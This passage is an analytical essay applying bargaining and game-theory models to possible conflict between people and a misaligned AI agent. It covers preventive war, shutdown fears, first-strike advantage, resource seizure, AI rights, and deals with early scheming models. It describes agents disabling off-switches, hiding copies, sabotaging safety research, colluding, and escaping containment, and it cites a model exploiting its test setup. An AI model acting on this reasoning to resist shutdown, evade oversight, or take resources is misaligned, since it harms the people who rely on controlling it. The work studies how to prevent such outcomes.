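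Small concessions may be easier than he suggests. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also helps them fight. They never go to war if each concession changes their chances of winning only slightly, because they can make a long series of small deals. Powell adapts the model so that war destroys a fraction d of the resources. War between very patient sides then becomes certain only if a concession can shift the chances of winning by at least d / (1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d is 20%. Allowing an agent slightly more computing power each year might shift them by much less than that. A reliable off-switch might shift them by more, since it could reduce an agent's chances from 50% to almost nothing.

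Giving the other side something to prevent an attack can also make it stronger and its next demand larger. Baliga and Sjöström call this *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. Computing power would be especially risky to give an agent, because the agent could use it to run more copies of itself or plan an attack. People would do better to offer something with no military use, if the agent wanted anything of that kind.

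### When peace is costly

The bargaining range also assumes that peace costs nothing to maintain. Powell considers a state that must keep spending on weapons to deter an attack and might prefer to fight once to end the expense. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship.

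Suppose people and an agent have even odds of winning a war and would divide everything equally, but each has to use 15% of the total every year to guard against the other. Each is left with 35%. War would permanently destroy 20%, but the winner would no longer need guards, so each side can expect 40% from fighting. Because guarding uses 30% in total, more than war would destroy, no division can satisfy both sides unless they find a way to protect themselves with fewer resources. That might be hard if the agent can hide copies of itself, since constant monitoring could take a lot of resources.

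Human leaders may also have their own reasons to fight. Powell models a country in which winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose the faction in power always gets 80% of the country's resources and its rivals get 20%. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance if they fight and win. If the country has a 90% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources at stake, the rulers can expect about 53% of the original total from war. They could expect only 50% from peace, even if the other side conceded everything.

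Goldstein also worries that leaders might start a war with AI to distract people from problems at home. AI systems would be convenient scapegoats because they are not human and might have taken many people's jobs.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they can't trust each other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate.

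Suppose war destroys 20% of what two sides are dividing, and whichever side attacks first has a 70% chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 56% of the original total from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. No division can satisfy both, because their shares would have to add up to at least 112%. If the sides have even odds when they attack simultaneously, no division is stable once striking first raises a side's chance of winning above 62.5%.

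Salib and Goldstein's standoff is an extreme case. Attacking a peaceful side brings 5,000, so each side would need at least that much to refrain, or 10,000 between them, but peace is worth only 6,000 in total. Their prisoner's dilemma is therefore consistent with Fearon's model, as a case where a surprise attack is so valuable that neither side can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

Fearon doubts that human wars often start this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they didn't reason that one side would attack no matter what deal they made. They had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes war more likely by shrinking the range of stable deals.

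The advantage of striking first could be larger with AI. People might be able to shut down an agent that was still in one data centre, but not one that had already spread its copies. The agent might be able to disable the systems people would use to shut it down. Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Backups would reduce this risk, since an agent that expected to survive a surprise attack would have less reason to launch one.

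### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's last main argument is that people and AI might be unable to limit a war once it started. He describes a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

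Human enemies often coordinate through *focal points*, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed the idea, gave a shoreline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as examples. Focal points tend to work when both sides have something similar to protect. For example, one army may spare the other's cities to keep its own safe.

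If an AI spared human cities and civilians, it might have none of its own for people to spare in return. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so people might not be able to attack them without killing many of their own. The ban on biological weapons would protect people but do little for an AI. Goldstein fears that without anything to exchange, even sides that wanted to limit a war might end up fighting a total one.

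Fearon thinks stag hunts between two states should be easy to solve by talking, and an AI agent could talk to people. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list, which might match each human city with a group of AI computers. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. An agent with its own chip factories and power stations would already have a lot to lose, so physical self-sufficiency could make limits easier to agree on.

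The fear of total war can also discourage war. In Goldstein's example, a limited war leaves the two sides 0.8 between them and a total war leaves only 0.2. With even odds, the bargaining range is 0.4 to 0.6 if they expect a limited war and 0.1 to 0.9 if they expect a total one. In the two-year example, a preventive attack that led to total war would be worth only 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36 to people, much less than the 1 they could get in the first year by waiting. Without focal points, a war would be more destructive, but both sides might also be less willing to start one.

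### How the agent feels about risk

So far, both sides have cared only about their average share. An agent that disliked risk would accept a smaller guaranteed share. Suppose its utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, is the square root of its share. It values a guaranteed half at √0.5 = 0.71 and a 60% chance of everything at 0.60, so it takes the half. An agent whose utility equals its share values the half at 0.50 and the gamble at 0.60, so it takes the gamble.

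That comparison assumes that war destroys nothing. If war destroys 20%, the gamble is worth only 0.48 to the second agent, so it also accepts the half.

| Agent's utility (illustrative, 60% chance of winning) | Smallest certain share it accepts if war destroys nothing | The same, if war destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of its share | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Equal to its share | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Square of its share | 0.77 | 0.62 |

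Fearon expects most leaders to resemble the first two agents because leaders normally want to keep the power they have. He compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example. There is no particular reason to expect training to make an agent as cautious as most leaders. The prime-number agent may value every chip equally, which would put it in the second row.

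An agent's goal might also lead it to prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Suppose its only goal is to complete a single calculation that needs 70% of all the chips. A guaranteed half is useless to it, but winning a war would leave it with 80%. People with a 40% chance of winning would expect to get 32% of the chips by fighting, so they would concede at most 68%, and no fixed division could prevent the war.

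Powell shows that a deal better than fighting still exists in cases like this. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as the war, and save everything the fighting would have destroyed. But the loser would have to hand over the chips and might prefer to fight for them. The two sides could also take turns, with the agent using all the chips until it finished its calculation, but people would then have to trust it to return them.

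## Whether a dominant agent would leave people anything

In Fearon's model, an agent that was certain to win a war, and could win it without damaging anything, would accept only a deal that gave it everything, so it would have no reason to share or draw lots. People would keep something only if the agent gained more with them alive and working, if removing them would use up or destroy too much, or if the agent cared about them at least a little.

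### Four ways to get zinc

Thompson asks whether such an agent would want people alive and working. In his model, a misaligned agent makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

Thompson begins with people who can still punish theft by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on the agent's electricity. The agent does best if it steals and nobody responds, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and people punish it. People punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, the agent expects them to act, so it trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they let the theft go. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive. An agent could exploit this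 by keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

Next, he supposes that punishment no longer works, but that equally strong rival agents control neighbouring areas. People can respond to a theft by moving some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local agent can either take everything at once (the grab) or take little enough each year that people stay (the skim). After a grab, it gets only what the people who remain produce (the leftovers). Skimming is at least as good when

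discount factor ≥ (grab − skim) / (grab − leftovers)

This is the grim-trigger condition, except that people flee instead of boycotting the agent. For example, if grabbing yields 100 once and then 20 a year, while skimming yields 50 a year, the agent skims when its discount factor is at least 0.625.

The same condition applies if one agent rules everywhere and people can't flee. The leftovers after a grab are now small because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, and on later work by Martin McGuire and Olson, for the idea that a ruler with a lasting claim on its subjects' output has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. With a discount factor of 0.95, a yearly tax of 50 is worth 1,000 to the agent, while seizing everything and then taking the leftovers is worth 480. The agent might also promise a fixed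 tax schedule or a cap on its share, since people who trusted the promise would produce more.

Thompson expects an agent with backups to be patient enough to tax people. He applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. This would give the slaves some protection from pointless cruelty, but the owner would still have reason to use cruelty that raised output.

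In his last case, the agent has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many agents have weak claims to the same zinc. If people produce a surplus, the agent steals it. They therefore produce only what they need and offer to make more if the agent pays in advance. They keep their promise because the agent would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. The agent pays in advance when

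discount factor ≥ value of ignoring people / value of trading with them

If trade with people is worth 60 to the agent and it could earn 40 by using its resources elsewhere, it will trade only if its discount factor is at least 0.67. If it could earn 55 elsewhere, its discount factor must be at least 0.92. A less patient agent ignores people, who then live at subsistence level.

Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but by his own payoffs, people do better when a patient agent pays in advance than when a monopolist taxes them. This is because he lets people refuse to produce in the credit case but gives them no choices in the monopoly case. The agent can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, but it could threaten to starve people until they made some, which the model doesn't allow. It might also take back its payment after receiving the zinc if it had paid in machines rather than food or medicine.

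He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the agent nor leave, and the agent cares little about the future.

### When machines would use the land better

Thompson's argument depends on human output being worth having, except when people can punish the agent. He expects that it will be, because of comparative advantage. He assumes that seizing everything would leave the agent with less in later years than taxing people would, because people produce less after losing everything. But the agent could also remove the people and put machines on their land.

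Suppose it takes 50 a year from people on some land, and machines there would yield 80 a year after running costs. Replacing the people brings in an extra 30 a year, which is worth 30 / 0.05 = 600 today at an interest rate of 5%. The agent replaces them if

cost of conversion < (machines' yearly yield − yearly takings from people) / interest rate

The cost of conversion includes removing the people, clearing the land and installing the machines. If machines would yield only 30 a year, 20 less than the people do, the agent leaves the people on the land even if conversion is free.

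| Machines' yearly yield (illustrative, people pay 50) | Interest rate | Agent replaces people if conversion costs less than… |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | Never replaces them |
| 60 | 5% | 200 |
| 80 | 5% | 600 |
| 80 | 2% | 1,500 |
| 80 | 100% | 30 |

In Thompson's model, patience protects people because a patient agent wants them to keep producing, but it has the opposite effect when machines would yield more than people pay. An agent that uses an interest rate of 2% will spend up to 1,500 to get rid of people, compared with 600 at 5%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a related conjecture by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents which value the future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They extrapolated this from results about simple decision problems.

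Flight is also less useful against an agent that wants land. People who move to a rival's territory take their labour with them but leave the land behind, which may be what the agent wanted. The rival also has to want them, and it has no reason to let them in if its machines would use the land better than the newcomers would.

People might be able to stay by paying the agent more. Suppose they produce 90 a year and need 30 to live. Replacing them would bring the agent 80 a year but cost 500 up front, which at 5% interest is equivalent to 25 a year. The agent therefore keeps them if they pay at least 55, which leaves them at most 35. If replacing them cost only 300, or 15 a year, they would have to pay at least 65, and they would starve because at most 25 would be left.

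Rapid growth could protect people for a while. If the agent's machines can double every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible, money it spends on conversion could have earned 100% a year elsewhere. It would then replace people only if conversion cost less than 30. But once it had filled the best empty land and its growth had slowed, it would have fewer good alternatives to converting inhabited land.

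### Competition for energy

Salib and Goldstein concede that energy is the hard case for their hope that trade will last, because workers need it too. They think an agent short of energy would do better to seize the world's power production and let people starve.

By a rough calculation, people might use sunlight much less efficiently than machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, an average of 116 watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food energy (an illustrative figure), a person needs about 86 square metres of farmland. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would produce about 2,000 watts on the same land.

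An agent short of energy would therefore keep a worker only if machines needed more than 2,000 watts to do the same work. If a humanoid robot used as much energy as a human body, as Davidson and Hadshar assume in one of their calculations, the panels could run twenty robots. This comparison leaves out the energy needed to make the robots and panels, but it also leaves out everything people need besides food. A few workers with very rare skills might be worth the farmland that feeds them, but most would not.

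Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful agent might help build fusion reactors. It would then be short of chips instead of energy, and could pay people in energy to do work that saved chip time. This might happen, but an agent that can build its own chips will keep building them until something else runs out. If energy is the eventual limit, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, fusion would only postpone the competition between the agent and people for energy.

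### The case that the agent would take everything

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that an agent with no preferences about the part of the universe people live in would strip it of resources whenever this yielded more resources than it used.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It can move resources between regions. Suppose it is indifferent to what happens in one region but could gather resources there in a way that yields more than it uses, as building solar panels does. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, they prove that every optimal plan takes something from the region.

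A similar theorem covers an agent that cares a little about people's region. Suppose the agent values the region's best state 10 units more than its worst, and could gain more than 10 units by using the region's resources elsewhere. Every optimal plan still takes some of those resources.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which starts as a 0, a 1 or a useless X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which leaves an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns every usable bit there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it does care about the region, it changes some 0s to 1s and burns nearly all the others. People who lived in the region and wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would probably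 lose it either way.

The theorems leave open how the agent would take people's resources. A yearly tax is one way to take them, so the theorems are compatible with Thompson's picture of people living under a rational autocrat. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent would trade if this were the easiest way to get resources from people, but they think trade would be easiest only if the agent were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

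They find it implausible that stripping Earth would take too many resources to be worthwhile, since people have managed to get a net gain from its energy. They estimate that, in addition to the sunlight it receives, each square metre of land holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things. That is only about ten days of sunlight, so over a year the agent could gain far more energy by covering the land with solar panels than by burning what grew there.

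### The price of a little sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system wouldn't lead a superintelligent agent to leave Earth alone, as some people expect. Suppose an agent surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). If it left a hole to let sunlight reach Earth, it would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy, or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but Yudkowsky argues that he wouldn't give away even a tiny part of his wealth for a goal he doesn't have.

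Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than that and couldn't get one for less. Similarly, the agent would sell people Earth's sunlight only if they could use it to make something the agent valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight. This is the same as the displacement condition, except that it leaves out the cost of conversion.

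The argument requires an agent that always wants more energy, because one satisfied with a few gigawatts would have no reason to surround the Sun. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to keep building more ambitious systems because those are more profitable. He adds that a lazy agent might build an energetic one to do its work, and that if an agent's goal had a hundred parts, one unlimited part would be enough to make it want more energy.

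He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the software and set it to output the answer. This is good evidence that a model can pursue a task persistently, but it doesn't show that the model would seek unlimited resources, because an agent can be just as persistent about a limited goal.

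In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares tell us little we didn't already know. We already knew that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as Thorstad grinds up coffee beans because he cares little for them. Their result about partial concern depends on how much weight the agent gives to people's region. Thorstad thinks designers would naturally make this weight large, in which case the agent would move resources *into* the region. A sophisticated agent might also refuse some trade-offs altogether, as Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even though he could use the money and even if he could get away with it.

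He is right that the theorems give no reason to expect the weight to be low. But he calls setting it "a simple matter", which I think is too optimistic. Salib's example of an AI that learned to collect useless keys shows that training can produce a different goal from the one the designers wanted. A large weight would also do little good if the agent valued the wrong thing. In the toy universe, an agent that cared a great deal about people's region would fill it with 1s, whether or not people wanted them.

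### What could protect people

People are safer when an agent would lose a lot by removing them. Salib and Goldstein point out that people facing defeat could destroy their own resources, as retreating armies have burned their crops. To avoid this loss, an agent would need weapons that killed people quickly and left everything else intact.

But the agent spends resources on conversion only once and benefits every year, and practice would probably reduce the amount needed. If conversion took 700 units and that amount fell by 10% a year, it would drop below the threshold of 600 after two years. A high resource requirement may therefore only delay people's removal.

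Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient agent to pollute less, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But if the agent has no use for anything people own, they may have nothing to pay it with.

If resources are easier to collect elsewhere, the agent may take those first. Suppose one of its machines could collect 100 units a year in the asteroid belt and 60 on inhabited land. It would send machines to the belt until crowding reduced the return there to 60, and then start sending them to inhabited land too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may be a better place to collect sunlight and cool computers, but point out that the agent could use both. To show that it would leave Earth alone, we would need to show that taking Earth too would not be worthwhile. The agent would also start on Earth, so farmland would be much closer than the asteroids while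 it was building its first rockets.

If the agent cared even slightly about people, that could make much more difference. Yudkowsky calculates that at 100 watts each, everyone alive could survive on 800 gigawatts, about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Even letting all of Earth's sunlight through would be worthwhile if the agent thought people's survival added a billionth to the value of everything else it could do, because it would gain about twice as much value as it gave up.

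That estimate assumes the agent already controls the Sun's whole output. Leaving people their land while it was still confined to Earth could slow its growth. If this delayed everything it did afterwards by a year, and it discounted the future at 5% a year, it would lose nearly 5% of the value of its future, about a hundred million times what it would lose by leaving the hole. At a discount rate of a millionth a year, it would lose only a millionth. An agent that cares slightly about people would therefore lose less by sparing them if it were patient, though patience would also make an indifferent agent willing to give up more to remove them.

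Yudkowsky doubts that the agent would have even this much concern. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. This would be a strong argument if an agent's concerns were random, but developers train AI systems on human writing and on tasks that people want done, so some concern for people seems much more likely than concern for an arbitrary thing.

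An agent that cared about people might still care in a way that didn't protect most of them. If it valued conversation with people, it could keep a few thousand to talk to and cover everyone else's farmland with solar panels.

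## Arrangements meant to keep cooperation worthwhile

An agent that cared about people in the right way might need no other reason to spare them, but nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. Most proposals for preventing conflict therefore accept premise 1 and try to make one of the other premises false. Some would give the agent property it could lose, or pay it for help while it still needs people. Others would keep part of its supply chain under human control.

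### A promise not to switch it off

If an agent might attack because it fears shutdown, people could promise not to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that stops people from deleting an AI system or changing its goals without its consent, but lets the developer keep it working on the developer's projects. In their original standoff, people got 5,000 by attacking a peaceful agent, which got 0. Under this law, people can only exploit the agent, which gets them 3,500 and leaves it 1,500. The agent obeys because fighting back would get it only 1,000.

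This peace requires people to keep exploiting the agent. If they left it alone, it would get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by leaving them alone too, so people who became kinder to AI would put themselves in danger.

The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. Let T be what people would get by attacking a peaceful agent, and x the amount that the law transfers to the agent. The agent obeys only if x is more than 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the agent to leaving it alone only if T − x is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if T is more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that when T is 3,999, the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the law can resolve it. Even when T is 5,000, the transfer must be less than 2,000, so the law would fail if the agent expected 2,000 or more from a fight.

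The agent would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Everything the law gives it comes out of people's share, so people will be tempted to repeal the law when keeping it means giving up a lot. They might not even have to repeal it, since a developer could leave an old model undeleted but give nearly all its computers to the replacement.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who damages them or what they own. The right to make contracts is of little use without the other two. If an agent couldn't own anything, its developer could take whatever it earned. If people could legally destroy it, their offers would sound like threats. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims'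 assets. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans to anyone it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

The package increases what the agent gets from trade and weakens premise 4. An agent with savings has reason to fear a fine, unlike one that owns nothing and expects deletion. A court can fit the penalty to the offence by taking some of the agent's money or banning it from a particular trade, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence.

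But people could repeal these rights too, or tax the agent until its property was worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would lose the benefits of trade if they did. They point out that many immigrants can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights are worthless.

That reply is weaker for an agent that saves a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that trade with it is worth 100 a year to people, or 2,000 today at an interest rate of 5%. Once its savings pass 2,000, people would gain by confiscating them even if trade then stopped forever. The agent could protect its savings by hiding them, but then courts couldn't reach them either, so it would again have little to fear from a fine.

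Salib and Goldstein argue that the law matters because judges, police and companies within a country follow what is written, so a judge won't enforce an AI system's contract just because game theory recommends it. Some scholars of international relations would doubt that the law matters at all, because they think powerful parties obey it only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein add that the law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because people would have to give something up to grant these rights, and doing so would signal that they intended to keep the peace.

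### Rights to withhold and duties to impose

Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, because a large population of coordinated copies might no longer need peace with people. They would also withhold the right to self-improve, since people who expected an agent to become much stronger might break their promises first. A right to privacy would let an agent develop new abilities in secret, making it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win a war.

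They would also attach duties to the rights an agent did have. It might have to:

- get human oversight before improving its own abilities
- stay out of weapons and political influence
- log what it used its computing power for
- give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the model

Courts usually base damages on the harm done, but a secret upgrade might do no harm for years. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the upgrade helped the agent escape human control. If people detected few upgrades, the penalty might have to exceed everything the agent owned.

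A ban on copying, like the company registration that Arbel and colleagues propose, would be easiest to enforce while agents ran on other people's chips. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system without rights might still copy itself across the internet, but the copies would be running on machines whose owners could find and wipe them. People could demand to inspect the factories of an agent that made its own chips, but if it refused, they would have to back down or use force. The ban would then work like an arms-control treaty, with no court able to enforce it.

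Law-abiding agents might help police the others, but they would have to act quickly. Suppose law-abiding agents add 10% to their chips each year, while a secret agent starts with a hundredth as many and doubles its chips every year. The secret agent would overtake them in less than eight years.

### When rights would increase the danger

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three classes. People can easily control a *low-power* system for as long as they like, so it poses little danger with or without rights. A *high-power* system could defeat people with almost no losses and has nothing to gain from trade, so rights would make no difference to it. Rights matter for a *moderate-power* system, which is dangerous but could lose a war and still benefits from dealing with people.

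Rights increase the danger if a moderate-power system uses them to become a high-power one. People would then face a war they could not win, instead of an earlier one they might have won. Salib and Goldstein still think rights are much more likely to reduce the danger, because in their model a moderate-power system without rights is almost certain to attack.

Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Suppose people have a 60% chance of winning a war with a moderate-power agent. If war is certain without rights, granting them is safer as long as the agent has less than a 40% chance of becoming a high-power system and attacking. But if the chance of war without rights is only 50%, people have an 80% chance of coming through safely without granting them, and granting them is safer only if the chance of that later attack is below 20%. Fearon's bargaining model gives reason to think war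 would not be certain, since both sides might find a deal they preferred to fighting.

Some agents are also hard to place in the three classes because people might be able to contain them while they were poor but not once they were rich. Salib and Goldstein classify such agents as moderate-power, because even without rights they could try to escape or persuade people to give them money. But if those attempts would probably fail, giving the agents bank accounts could let them build the wealth they needed to escape containment. This is a reason for caution about Salib and Goldstein's advice that it is better to grant rights too early than too late.

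### Making seizure less rewarding

People could also act on premise 5 by becoming harder to rob. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch doesn't have to be perfect. In the report's first example, seizure cost the agent 30 units of effort and brought it 100, for a gain of 70, while going it alone gained it 50. If an off-switch had a one-in-five chance of stopping the agent after it had spent the effort, seizure would be worth 80 − 30 = 50, the same as going it alone. A more reliable switch would make leaving people alone the better choice, though it wouldn't give the agent a reason to trade with them.

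They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were about to lose. Most everyday computing uses other hardware, so this would hurt the agent far more than it hurt people. But it would only deter an agent that still depended on that production. The system could also give the agent a reason to disable it first, which would make a surprise attack more valuable.

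### Deals with an early schemer

Changing the law could take years, but a developer could offer one of its own models a deal much sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers models that *scheme*, or behave well for strategic reasons while secretly working against their developers. It focuses on early schemers, meaning those with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

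An early scheming model is in a weak position. It can sabotage safety research, but its developer will soon replace it. It benefits from the sabotage only if a later model escapes human control and then does something for it in return. The later model may have different goals and has made no agreement with its predecessor. Redwood Research tentatively compares the early model to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will reward them, which has had mixed results historically.

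The developer could offer a more dependable reward by donating money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model might show that it is misaligned, reveal security flaws, explain the signals its copies use to collude, or stop its sabotage. The trustees could spend the money on any harmless purpose the model chose, such as a favourite cause or computing time for its copies.

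Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its word. The developer would therefore have to preserve the model and records of what it did. The delay would discourage an impatient model, but it would give a patient one a reason to want people to stay in control, since they would be paying it.

How much people would have to offer depends on the AI systems' chance of taking over. Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) gives a rough example in which people sincerely offer a united group of AI systems half of all future resources. There is a 50% chance that people will keep the promise, and the systems halve the offer's value again because they can't be sure the evidence is real. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to them, more than a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success.

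If a failed takeover and a broken promise both leave the agent with nothing, and its utility equals its share, the offer has to satisfy

share offered > chance of takeover / chance that people will pay

The table uses Finnveden's combined 25% chance of payment. It also includes the more cautious agent, whose utility is the square root of its share.

| Chance of a successful takeover (illustrative) | Smallest acceptable offer if utility equals share | The same, if utility is the square root of share |
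|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

Above 25%, no offer would persuade either agent, because even a promise of everything would be less likely to be kept than an attack would be to succeed. Deals are therefore most useful before an agent has its own factories and hidden backups. After that, people would gain more by becoming easier to trust than by offering more.

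Some agents would be much easier to satisfy. If a millionth of the universe's resources would be enough, Finnveden thinks an agent that had helped people would probably get it even without a promise, because one person in a thousand might be grateful enough to give it a thousandth of what they had. A strong promise might raise the agent's chance of getting that share by about ten percentage points.

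Finnveden also roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10% of its equity to AI systems, the risk of takeover might fall by around 1% of its original level, or 0.1 percentage points given his own view of that risk. That reduction could be worth paying for, given the harm a takeover might do, but nearly all of the risk would remain.

### Whether either side would believe the other

A developer controls almost everything a model sees, and so could invent a foundation, get a confession and then erase the model's memory of the conversation. Finnveden's partial answer is that a model that is easy to fool is probably not very dangerous. A model capable of taking over may also be better at telling real evidence from fake.

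Another advantage of promises that require few resources is that they can be easier to keep than to fake. A developer might find it simpler to run a calculation that a model had asked for than to forge emails and videos of people arranging it. Promises that require many resources may be easier to fake. One reader of Finnveden's notes worried that AI companies would promise things they couldn't guarantee, since no company knows how much power it will have in the distant future. Breaking such promises could make later ones harder to believe.

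*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends concentrating on deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. This avoids much of the problem but may exclude the agents people most need to deal with. As Finnveden observes, AI systems that care mainly about the near future are less likely to attempt a takeover. A deal with such a system could still be valuable if it revealed that the developer's training methods had failed.

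Even a small, immediate payment carries some risk. Another reader pointed out that an agent might ask for scientific simulations that looked harmless but helped it take over later.

People also need to know that the model can keep its side of the deal. A model that agrees to a deal in one conversation may have no record of it in the next. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about it. Neither method would reach copies that had escaped to other servers, so the agent itself would have to tell them about the deal, and they would have to be inclined to honor it.

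A model might also accept a deal when it has nothing to offer. It may never have sabotaged anything and may be saying yes for no particular reason. Redwood Research would pay only models that were scheming and could help, though this would reward disloyalty and leave honest models with nothing. A comment under *Making deals with early schemers* suggests using acceptance as evidence when testing for scheming, and warns that a confession is worth much less if it doesn't convince sceptics.

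These arrangements don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AI systems only have to act as though they can make deals. Redwood Research proposes testing whether models that underperform on purpose will make a deal, and it stresses that the experimenters should deliver what they promise.

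### Keeping some of the work in human hands

An agent loses its reason to keep a deal once it can do without people, so people might try to postpone that point. Salib and Goldstein suggest a rule against AI systems getting better at certain tasks that people still do best. The rule would affect premises 2 and 3. They accept that it would also deprive people of useful services. For example, if the law reserved surgery for human surgeons, patients would miss out on better surgery by machines.

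If the reserved task is an essential step in making machines, the loss grows every year. The agent in the earlier example starts with 1,000 machines and doubles them annually, but it needs a human-made part that limits it to 20,000 new machines a year. If no machines wear out, the limit has no effect for the first five years.

| Year (illustrative) | Machines without the limit | Machines with the limit | Output forgone |
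|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 52,000 | 19% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 92,000 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 132,000 | 87% |

People would share this loss if they owned some of the machines or traded with the agent. They might accept a rule that reduced output by 19%, but a government that kept it until the tenth year would give up most of its potential economy, and a rival that had dropped the rule could have almost eight times as many machines. The agent's incentive to learn to make the part itself would grow just as fast. People could raise the limit by training more workers, but they would have to double the workforce every year to keep up.

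Requiring formal human approval would waste much less than requiring human labour. Each new chip could, for instance, be locked until several people in different countries had entered a code. But the agent would need the code only because the chip was designed to require it, so once the agent could make its own chips, it could leave the lock out. Before then, it could bribe or threaten the people with the codes. A part that the agent doesn't know how to make gives people stronger protection, though they may not be able to choose which part that is or how long the protection lasts.

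People could also try to stay useful by learning new skills. Salib and Goldstein think the wages AI systems offered would show people which skills to learn. The systems might also pay for training or for devices that connect human brains to computers, as American companies invest in workers overseas. But people might not learn fast enough. Many American workers never recovered from losing their jobs to Chinese competition in the early 2000s, and an advantage over AI might last only a few years. An agent would also pay for training only while it expected to get more from the trained person than from a machine that cost the same.

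### What mutual dependence changes

Salib and Goldstein's standoff is between two sides that could each destroy the other and carry on alone. But by the time an agent is dangerous, people may rely on it to run power grids and supply chains, and it may rely on them for repairs. An attacker would then lose the other side's work. In the standoff, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000. If attacking a peaceful side brings A, peace is the better choice when

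chance that the other side is peaceful > 1,000 / (4,000 − A)

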